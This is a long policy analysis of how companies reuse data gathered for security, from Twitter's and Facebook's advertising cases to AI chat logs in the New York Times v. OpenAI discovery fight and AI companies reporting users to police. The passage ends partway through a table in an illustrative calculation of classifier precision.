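The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's compatibility test. When an American company reuses data it collected for security, the legal dispute is usually about what it told people at the time of collection. The main precedents concern phone numbers that Twitter and Facebook collected for security and used for advertising. AI companies also have to decide whether to reuse conversations, which reveal far more than phone numbers.

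### Twitter's security phone numbers

In 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts. It used this information to reset passwords, unlock blocked accounts and run two-factor authentication, in which a user logs in with a password and a one-time code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that more than 140 million users gave Twitter these details between 2014 and 2019 after it told them the information was for security. Twitter did not say it would also use the information for advertising.

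Advertisers uploaded lists of people they wanted to reach, and Twitter matched the lists against the security details through two services, Tailored Audiences and Partner Audiences, according to EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data*. Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019, calling it an error and saying it could not tell how many people were affected.

According to Wernick's *Twitter's Deceptive Use of Customer Account Security Data*, the government filed its complaint on May 25, 2022, along with a settlement that Twitter had signed. The government accused Twitter of deceiving consumers, which the FTC Act forbids, and of violating a 2011 FTC order not to misrepresent how it protected their information. It also accused Twitter of falsely claiming to comply with Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe. CBS News reported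 that the scheme barred companies from using data in ways that conflicted with the purposes users had authorized. A form of purpose limitation therefore applied to Twitter in the United States, but only because Twitter had promised to follow it.

Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about 3% of its annual revenue and roughly $1.07 for each user who had supplied details. The order also barred Twitter from profiting from the data and required it to tell users what it had done, limit employees' access to personal data and offer ways to secure an account without a phone number.

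### The experiment on Facebook

Outsiders detected Facebook's use of security data for advertising. In *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues (2019) developed a test for whether advertisers could reach a user through a particular phone number.

Facebook let advertisers upload a list of phone numbers or email addresses and showed them roughly how many active users it matched. To hide individuals, it rounded the true count in steps of two, added or subtracted noise, and rounded the result to a multiple of ten. The noise depended on the list, so uploading the same list again gave the same estimate. The researchers got around this by padding each list with different dummy numbers, which matched nobody but changed the noise. They collected 1,225 estimates per list. If a list was on the edge of a rounding step, one more matching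 user moved about a tenth of the estimates from the lowest value to higher ones, a shift large enough to detect.

For the test itself, they bought new SIM cards and discarded any number that already matched a user. They added a clean number to one of their own accounts for two-factor authentication, chose the strictest privacy settings and checked the number daily. It became targetable after 22 days. The researchers confirmed such results by aiming an advert at the number and checking that the account received it. They repeated the procedure with other sources of contact details:

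| How Facebook obtained the detail | When advertisers could target it |
|---|---|
| User's profile, after verification | Within 6 days |
| Messenger app | After 9 days |
| Alerts about unrecognized logins | After 17 days |
| Two-factor authentication | After 22 days |
| A friend's phone contacts | After 36 days |
| WhatsApp, which Facebook owns | Not within a month |
| A list uploaded by an advertiser | Never became targetable |

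The experiment used only the researchers' three accounts and a handful of phone numbers and email addresses, so it can't show how many people Facebook targeted this way. But it is strong evidence of the practice. Facebook admitted in September 2018 that it might use two-factor numbers for advertising, as Fleishman (2018) reported in *Facebook Can Target Your Phone Number for Ads*. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that the admission contradicted what Facebook's representatives had said earlier.

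Facebook's website displayed the message "Only you will see your number" on the screen where users added a phone number for security. Using the number for advertising didn't literally break this promise, since an advertiser who already had the number didn't need to see it. The screen also linked to a general data policy that allowed Facebook to use the information it held to select adverts. The mobile app gave no explanation.

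Facebook later told Privacy International (2019) that it had stopped using new phone numbers provided for two-factor authentication to match or deliver adverts. In July 2019, a $5 billion FTC settlement barred Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if users had supplied them for security features.

### How the numbers reached the advertising systems

Neither company has fully described its internal systems, but a simple explanation fits both cases. The company stores security numbers with other contact details, where the advertising team's software can read them. The records don't show why the user supplied each number, so the software treats security numbers like any others.

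Twitter could not count the people affected, which supports this explanation because a purpose field would have made the count much easier. The WhatsApp result also fits. WhatsApp had its own app and privacy policy, and the phone number given to it did not reach Facebook's advertising system during the test, although Venkatadri and colleagues caution that the result might differ in other circumstances.

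Under these conditions, a company can break its promise without anyone deciding to. For example, an engineer building a matching tool might ask for verified phone numbers and receive all of them, including those users gave for security.

The same thing could happen to a flagged conversation. If a company stores flagged chats unlabeled among all the others, a training team that selects chats by date and opt-out status will include them. To prevent this, the company could label each record with its permitted purposes and make the database refuse requests for any other purpose. Copies and classifier scores would need the same label, and every program that reads the data would have to follow it. A single program that didn't could defeat the scheme, as happened with the NSA's alert list.

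### What AI companies say about reusing chats

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train its models on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and would keep the data for five years. The new terms covered old conversations only if the user resumed them. The Stack notes that the change did not cover business, government or education customers, or developers who use the API. The opt-out does not fully cover flagged chats, which weakens the user's choice.

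Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and adverts they see. The change took effect that December in most countries, and users could not opt out except by avoiding the assistant. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to select adverts. This exclusion depends on the topic, so it does not protect a chat just because a safety system has flagged it. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors who review Meta's AI chats to improve its models have seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

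OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, and Futurism describes them as reportedly quite lucrative. At the launch, OpenAI said it would choose adverts to suit the conversation, keep chats private from advertisers and let users turn off personalization. It also said it would not place adverts near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Like Meta's, this exclusion depends on the topic and not on a safety flag. OpenAI's own software can still read chats to select adverts without breaking the promise to keep them from advertisers. Users can opt out of training but not safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (Çıtak, 2025).

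All three companies reserve the right to change their policies by giving notice. In the United States, notice may not be enough for data they already hold. Gateway Learning, an education company, promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC acted against the company, treating the retroactive change as unfair. An AI company that promised never to use safety logs for advertising would therefore take a legal risk if it reversed the promise for existing logs without users' express consent. It could change the rule for future chats much more easily.

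### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user wants, then rates and criticizes several possible replies. This work is meant to improve the chatbot, for instance by making it flatter users less, and is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews.

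The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past ChatGPT activity, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI replied that a model first removes personal information from conversations, and acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Cox also asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that human reviewers also read conversations from users who have the training setting switched on, and said it removes account identifiers first.

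Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI may respond as it did in another case, in which a user accuses it of passing queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the user had consented to terms that say it may disclose prompts to third parties.

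The help page and the terms will make it harder for the users to prove that OpenAI concealed the practice. Their better argument is that ordinary people would not have expected it. In some of the prompts that Cox saw, people asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents were more concerned about these conversations than about email.

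Whether the reviewers can identify anyone matters less under European law. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them.

Product review and safety review are also not fully separate. OpenAI instructs the contractors to escalate conversations with potential safety concerns, so a chat selected for product improvement can lead to a safety investigation. Users may find that easier to accept than having a chat collected for safety review used for product improvement, but both kinds of transfer need a rule about who receives the chat and what they may do with it.

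### Anthropic's security intelligence work

A company may also want to use conversations to protect its own staff. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. The article draws on job advertisements, a podcast interview with two Anthropic security managers and earlier press coverage. In one incident, the risk-detection company Samdesk warned Anthropic that organizers had moved a protest earlier, and Anthropic took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime.

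Anthropic did not respond to the magazine. In July it had told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early.

Only one of Boguslaw's examples comes from Claude chats. Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. Anthropic declined to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy. Boguslaw criticizes the company for reporting someone and then withholding the evidence. The refusal kept the messages out of police files but left officers unable to judge how serious the threat was.

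The report is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic uses its safety logs against activists. Detecting a threat to kill someone is an ordinary part of misuse monitoring, whoever the target is. Searching the logs for people who plan to attend a lawful protest would be repurposing, but none of the examples involves this. The risk is that the company decides what counts as a threat to itself. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* warned that AI companies will face more pressure to over-disclose as they become more hated.

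Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how its Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse of Claude, uses the findings to strengthen safeguards and shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. The job advertisement was for a different team, which protects employees. If that team could freely read the misuse records, Anthropic would have the same kind of shared access that probably let phone numbers collected for security reach advertisers. A sensible rule would let the Threat Intelligence team pass on a specific threat but bar the employee security team from searching the logs.

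### What US law can do about a broken promise

The FTC can act when a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. A general clause in a privacy policy may not protect a company that gives a misleading explanation on the screen where it asks for the data.

Remedies can include deleting AI models as well as data. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition, to delete the models it had developed with their photos. An AI company that trained on safety logs after promising not to could face a similar order, which might hurt it more than a fine.

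The FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first act of deception. It could penalize Twitter because the company was already under a 2011 FTC order. States can seek penalties under their own consumer laws, and they have become more active against AI companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced on October 14, alleging a variety of violations.

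Users cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they turn to other laws. The user who accuses OpenAI of passing queries to Meta and Google brings claims under federal and Californian wiretap law, among others, and seeks statutory damages, which do not require proof of financial loss. PPC Land reports that the user seeks either $10,000 or $100 a day under the federal law. Consent is a defence to the federal wiretap claim, so the wording of OpenAI's terms is important.

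The FTC has a much weaker case against a company that never promised to restrict how it uses its logs. It can still call a practice unfair, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. An embarrassing advert would rarely meet that test. A company that openly reserves the right to use flagged chats for any business purpose may therefore face less risk of FTC action than one that makes a narrow promise and breaks it.

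Some laws apply even when a company has made no promise. California requires many businesses to use personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another compatible purpose. Federal law requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. A proposed class action from October 2026 accuses OpenAI of training its models on data from millions of young users without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

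## ChatGPT conversations ordered produced in the New York Times lawsuit

A lawsuit can expose a company's logs even if the company has kept its promises about how it uses them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build AI products. By January 2026, OpenAI had given the Times and other publishers access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations from users who had no part in the dispute.

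The case is now one of about a dozen that Judge Sidney Stein is handling together in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on disputes over evidence, and either side can object to her rulings before Stein. The main question is whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, which needs no licence. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT sometimes repeats their articles nearly word for word, and its conversations with users are the best evidence of that.

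### The order to keep deleted conversations

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. The side making the request does not have to show probable cause, as police must to get a warrant.

A company that is sued, or should expect to be, must also suspend routine deletion of anything that may be relevant, which lawyers call a litigation hold. Otherwise, a defendant could let routine deletion destroy the evidence. A company can't escape this duty by promising customers that it will delete their data, and OpenAI's published policy on deleted chats makes an exception for legal obligations.

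The Times reminded OpenAI of the duty in January 2024. A year later OpenAI was still deleting conversations, and the publishers asked Wang to intervene. She at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve all conversations, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the ones users had deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, *Order*, 2025). Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that this included temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Wang soon declined to reconsider, saying it was too early to judge proportionality.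 District Judge Stein left the order in place in June, Law360 reported.

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of September 26, 2025, except for certain accounts listed by web domain. Wang approved the agreement on October 9, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan describe in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. Except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already segregated, which could include chats that Americans had deleted that summer.

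Business customers with zero data retention were outside the order because OpenAI stored none of their prompts or answers. According to a sanctions motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of publishers that includes the Times, OpenAI also said it had no "possession, custody, or control" of the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. That claim gives weaker protection than zero retention, because a judge can disagree about who controls a record that exists. Zero retention has to be in place before a company is sued, because after that it can't start deleting relevant logs to keep them from the other side.

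### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI compresses its conversation logs before putting them into long-term storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It told the court that finding every mention of the Times would mean decompressing billions of chats, so the two sides agreed to use a sample.

In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked Wang for 120 million, then accepted 20 million while reserving the right to seek more. In August they picked the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began unpacking them and removing personal details.

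In October the publishers demanded the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations related to their articles. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She refused to reconsider, and Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

### Relevance

In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order went far beyond the publishers' request for chat logs "related to" their content. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would qualify, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

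The publishers later said that 14% to 24% of chats were relevant, because a study of ChatGPT use had put that share in a category called "Seeking Information". OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Wang that the category would include questions about how to poach an egg. OpenAI was right, since a user's request for information doesn't show that the chatbot copied a newspaper.

Wang's better reason for treating the other conversations as relevant was that even chats unconnected to the publishers' articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. OpenAI had publicly called the repetition of articles "a rare bug", and the publishers needed to see ordinary conversations as well as suspicious ones to test that claim.

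This justifies giving the publishers some unrelated chats, but perhaps not nearly 20 million. OpenAI could have produced every conversation that matched a search, plus a random sample of 100,000 others, enough to show what people ordinarily use ChatGPT for. But the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search to find every paraphrase and partial copy.

### Proportionality and the offer to search

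OpenAI proposed searching for the relevant conversations, partly by matching short runs of words from the articles. It cited *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), in which another judge of the same court told the parties to use search terms on chats from a weight-loss app because the plaintiffs had no right to the irrelevant chats. That dispute concerned the chats of about 2,500 users.

The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI answered that litigants routinely exchange search terms and that the parties had already done so in this case. It also pointed out that the Times had resisted producing 82,150 of its own AI chat logs because, the Times argued, the demand was disproportionate.

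Wang relied partly on a music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic, in which the company produced five million prompts and answers. The comparison was weak because Anthropic had offered the whole set, so the judge there never had to decide whether to compel it. Her more persuasive reason was that OpenAI had spent time and money removing personal details from all 20 million conversations, which made little sense if it had always meant to hand over only a few hundred.

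Stein held that OpenAI had identified no case requiring a judge to order the least burdensome form of discovery or to explain rejecting a party's alternative. He reviewed Wang's decision only for clear error or a mistake of law, so his ruling means that she was allowed to reject the search and that another judge could lawfully accept one.

### Privacy

OpenAI's main precedent was *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam* (2010). A trial judge had ordered defendants to give the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of wiretapped conversations. The Second Circuit reversed the order because the judge had not limited it to relevant conversations. It also said that a protective order, which restricts who may see discovery material and how they may use it, did not adequately protect the people on the recordings.

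Stein distinguished the case because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could keep them. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. The protections she had counted were the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of personal details, and the protective order.

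The argument from voluntary disclosure resembles the third-party doctrine, which *Chatrie* narrowed five months later. But *Chatrie* does not directly limit what a newspaper can obtain in discovery. Stein's distinction also leaves out what users expect. People who type a medical question into ChatGPT choose to share it with OpenAI, but few would expect that choice to count in favour of showing it to a publisher's lawyers.

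### What removing personal details can achieve

De-identification means removing the details that link a record to a person. OpenAI's process was meant to remove direct identifiers. The company told Wang that the process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as source code, trading strategies, medical details or finances.

Such details can still identify someone when combined. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter of complaint and mentions being the only night-shift pharmacist at a hospital in a particular town. A program can remove the user's name but leave that description, and any colleague who read it would know who the user was.

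OpenAI cited the internet company AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 users, with their names removed. Two Times reporters identified one user from her searches. The comparison somewhat overstates the risk, because AOL's data showed many searches by the same person and anyone could download it. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and the sample drew on them evenly, it would contain one in a thousand, so a user with 500 chats would probably have none in it. Still, one long conversation can reveal more than a month of searches.

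Removing more from the logs makes them less useful as evidence. OpenAI had warned that it would strengthen the removal process if it had to hand over everything. The sample it produced on December 15, 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. At a hearing in January, Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

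The publishers complain that even this version hides some of their own names and web addresses. News articles are full of the names of people, places and organisations, so a tool that masks these names to protect users will also mask the copying the publishers want to find. A company that removes names from safety logs would face the same problem, since an investigator may need the name of a target or a chemical supplier to understand a threat.

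### What the protective order can achieve

The protective order applies whatever the chats reveal. For example, the publishers' lawyers and experts may not use a confession in a chat for a news story, and a judge could punish them if they did. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it also used technical controls to restrict access and prevent the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant.

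These measures limit what readers can do with a conversation but don't stop them from reading it, so an expert who recognises a neighbour will still know what the neighbour wrote. After Wang's order, other plaintiffs in the combined litigation asked to inspect all 20 million conversations, so the number of readers may grow. A protective order also works only if somebody notices a breach, which is difficult when the affected users don't know their chats are in the sample.

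### The 88 million additional conversations

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous and recently discovered. The parties were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential conference that Friday.

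The total matches two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that the publishers describe in their sanctions motion. They say OpenAI assembled both for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and block the repetition of copyrighted text, and had removed personal details from the larger one by June 2023. The project was a form of model oversight, since OpenAI collected the conversations to find and fix a fault in its product. Its opponents in the lawsuit later obtained them as evidence of that fault.

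This could discourage companies from studying their own systems. But a rule that shielded every internal test would let companies hide known defects from the people those defects harmed.

### The dispute over sanctions

The publishers filed the sanctions motion on July 9, 2026. They allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not readily search its logs for their articles, although it had tools to do so. They also say OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. According to the motion, OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

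The publishers want Stein's court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs show substantial copying of their work. They also want the jury told of those findings. In its August reply, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery.

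The motion is one side's account, and much of the testimony it relies on is redacted in the public version. If the allegations are true, they weaken OpenAI's best privacy argument, because its offer to search for the relevant conversations required the publishers to trust its description of its own tools. They would also mean that OpenAI failed to keep some of the chats it had publicly objected to keeping. In September both sides asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial.

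### How far the precedent reaches

The Times had no safety or security purpose and accused no ChatGPT user of wrongdoing. It obtained the conversations under the ordinary rules that apply to any company's emails and sales records, so a narrow privacy policy would not have prevented the disclosure.

The case threatens users less than it may seem to, because OpenAI was the defendant, its product's behaviour was at issue, and the publishers did not ask for users' identities. The rulings do not settle what a divorcing spouse or an employer could obtain from OpenAI when it is not a party to the dispute.

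Safety logs could be more clearly relevant to a lawsuit than most of the 20 million conversations were to the Times. Someone who sues an AI company over a dangerous answer could argue that flagged chats and classifier scores show what the company knew and when. A judge would probably apply the same tests of relevance and proportionality to these records, unless a statute shields them, as some do for records of accident investigations. Anthropic keeps flagged chats and classifier scores for years, so it would have many more to hand over than a company that deleted them after 30 days.

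## AI companies reporting users to the police

OpenAI fought to keep its users' conversations from newspapers, but it sends some to the police without waiting for a court order. American law allows this in an emergency and leaves the decision to the company. A mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 drew attention to how OpenAI makes that decision.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The messages referred to gun violence. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, citing press reports, says that about a dozen employees reviewed them and discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, and no Canadian or American law required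 it to do so.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted investigators. After the shooter's name became public, the company found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, so the ban had apparently not kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT.

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI had not shown the chats to the public or the Canadian government, which makes it hard to judge whether a careful reviewer should have foreseen the attack. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report eight months earlier.

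### The old and new thresholds

OpenAI's stated test for telling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account.

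In the letter, OpenAI announced "more flexible" criteria for reporting users to the police, which a conversation can meet even if the user does not discuss the target, means and timing of the violence. OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these criteria. According to the letter, work on the criteria was under way several months earlier, so it probably began before the shooting.

OpenAI's current test, published in April, is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It no longer includes the words "serious physical", though this may be loose drafting, since the surrounding text is about violence. The larger change is in the evidence, because when a user has mentioned no date, reviewers have to infer from tone, history and circumstances that the danger is imminent. This gives them more discretion and makes their decisions harder for outsiders to check.

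A separate threshold determines which conversations reach a reviewer at all. OpenAI promised to reassess that one periodically too.

### Two arrests in Florida

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages turned into threats to rape his former girlfriend and to kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI.

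The fullest account is 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*. It describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT about a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and whom OpenAI reported to law enforcement. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A deputy who read them thought the man was rehearsing and planning rather than vaguely venting. Police visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her.

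He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. He faced up to 25 years in prison, but a plea deal gave him eight years' probation and no felony conviction on his record. His lawyer said he did not own the guns he had told ChatGPT about, according to 박 (2026) in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

This is a good case for reporting, because the police found a real victim with evidence of her own. Leaving out ChatGPT's replies reduced what the police saw, but someone who reads only one side of a conversation can't tell whether the chatbot calmed the user down or encouraged him.

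There is less evidence about the other arrest. On September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude that she intended to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next morning she allegedly mentioned a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and its reviewers reported them. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed this. Deputies detained her at home, and she is charged with making a written threat. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a diary. If she wrote only to Claude, only Anthropic's staff would have read the threat, so a court may have to decide whether a message to a chatbot counts as a threat to anyone.

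Anthropic says it discloses user data without legal process only if it believes an emergency may cause imminent physical harm or death. When a man threatened its chief executive, Anthropic told San Francisco police about him but withheld his messages. The Florida arrest report describes what the woman wrote, which suggests that Anthropic shared more in that case.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

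Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the gunman in an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Investigators subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting past, present or future crimes to the police.

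Florida filed a civil case on June 1 and in September sought to stop OpenAI's development work, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). That month, Attorney General Uthmeier also proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

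The accusation of aiding a crime is about ChatGPT's answers, which are a matter for model oversight, while the demand for reporting policies is about misuse monitoring. That demand gives AI companies a reason to report more people, since a company that fails to report a killer may now face prosecutors, whereas reporting a harmless user risks a complaint or bad publicity.

### Canada's Bill C-34

After meeting OpenAI in February, Canada's justice minister threatened to legislate if the company did not change its approach. The government introduced Bill C-34, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), on June 10. It is separate from Bill C-22, the bill on retaining metadata, and it does not require chatbot companies to report users to the police. Companies it regulates would have to do the following:

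- If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.
- The company must tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria and processes it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury.
- It must also disclose how many times it notified the police, which agencies it told and in what circumstances.

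Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that companies would not have to search their services for harmful content. Their submissions could not include personal information, and the published versions would have to omit the circumstances of each notification. Approved researchers could request some company data, but the inventory they would choose from excludes the content of conversations.

These rules limit what the commission, researchers and the public learn about users, but the bill's provisions on chatbots do not limit what the police may do with a conversation that a company volunteers. The provisions also let the cabinet require further measures "to address situations" in which a user expresses an intention to kill. That wording might be broad enough to let a later government require companies to notify the police without a new statute.

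Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will read the disclosure rule as encouragement to report users, and that police will receive private chats they would otherwise need a judge's approval to obtain. That is plausible, since no company will want to tell a regulator that it has no criteria for reporting users. But the rule would also expose companies that report users too freely, and it would do this better if they also had to disclose how many of their reports the police found groundless. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government tabled in October while the bill was still before the House, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects.

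### Whether reporting serves the purpose of monitoring

Solomon said after the February meeting that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Van Dort argues that voluntary reporting leaves the public dependent on each company's discretion, and proposes requiring companies to report to a tipline, with experts deciding what to pass to the police. The underlying argument is that a company achieves little by searching conversations for people planning violence if it only closes their accounts, because they can still carry out their plans.

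The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot tells people and making companies monitor what people tell it. He warns that if the reporting threshold is too low, users could face police investigations over private writing. The same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle those too. He thought OpenAI's original approach sounded reasonable, and he wants companies to publish their standards and annual totals before governments consider changing the threshold. The sociologist Mike Zajko told BetaKit that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people type into ChatGPT, including messages from people with mental health problems.

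The Tumbler Ridge flag came from misuse monitoring, which OpenAI was using to look for users with violent plans. Reporting someone who seems about to kill serves that purpose. The surveillance started when OpenAI scanned the messages, so critics are partly mistaken when they say that a lower reporting threshold turns a model safeguard into surveillance of users. The threshold determines how many people suffer consequences from the surveillance.

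The criticism does apply to model oversight, which often doesn't need users' names. If OpenAI recorded whether ChatGPT refuses to help plan a shooting, and kept names in those records so that it could report people to the police, it would turn a check on the model into surveillance of its users.

The argument for reporting also gets weaker as the threshold for reporting falls. Someone who has named no target, weapon or date may still be dangerous, but a company that reports many such people is giving the police general intelligence about troubled customers. The threshold also restricts only the company. If a conversation reported because of a threat also mentions drugs or a visa problem, nothing in OpenAI's criteria stops the police from acting on that.

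### An illustrative calculation

Dangerous users are so rare that even an excellent classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, roughly ChatGPT's weekly total in late 2025, and 800 of them are plotting violence. Suppose the classifier detects 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Apart from the number of users, these figures are invented for illustration.

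The classifier finds 792 plotters but also flags about 800,000 innocent people, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is roughly 0.1%. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in a million.

Human review can improve this greatly. At OpenAI, a reviewer can dismiss a flag or escalate it, and investigators then assess the most serious cases against structured criteria. Suppose each of these two stages keeps 90% of the plotters and 1% of the innocent users:

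| Stage | Plotters remaining | Innocent users remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 792 | About 800,000 | 0.1% |
| First human review | 713 | About 8,000 | 8% |
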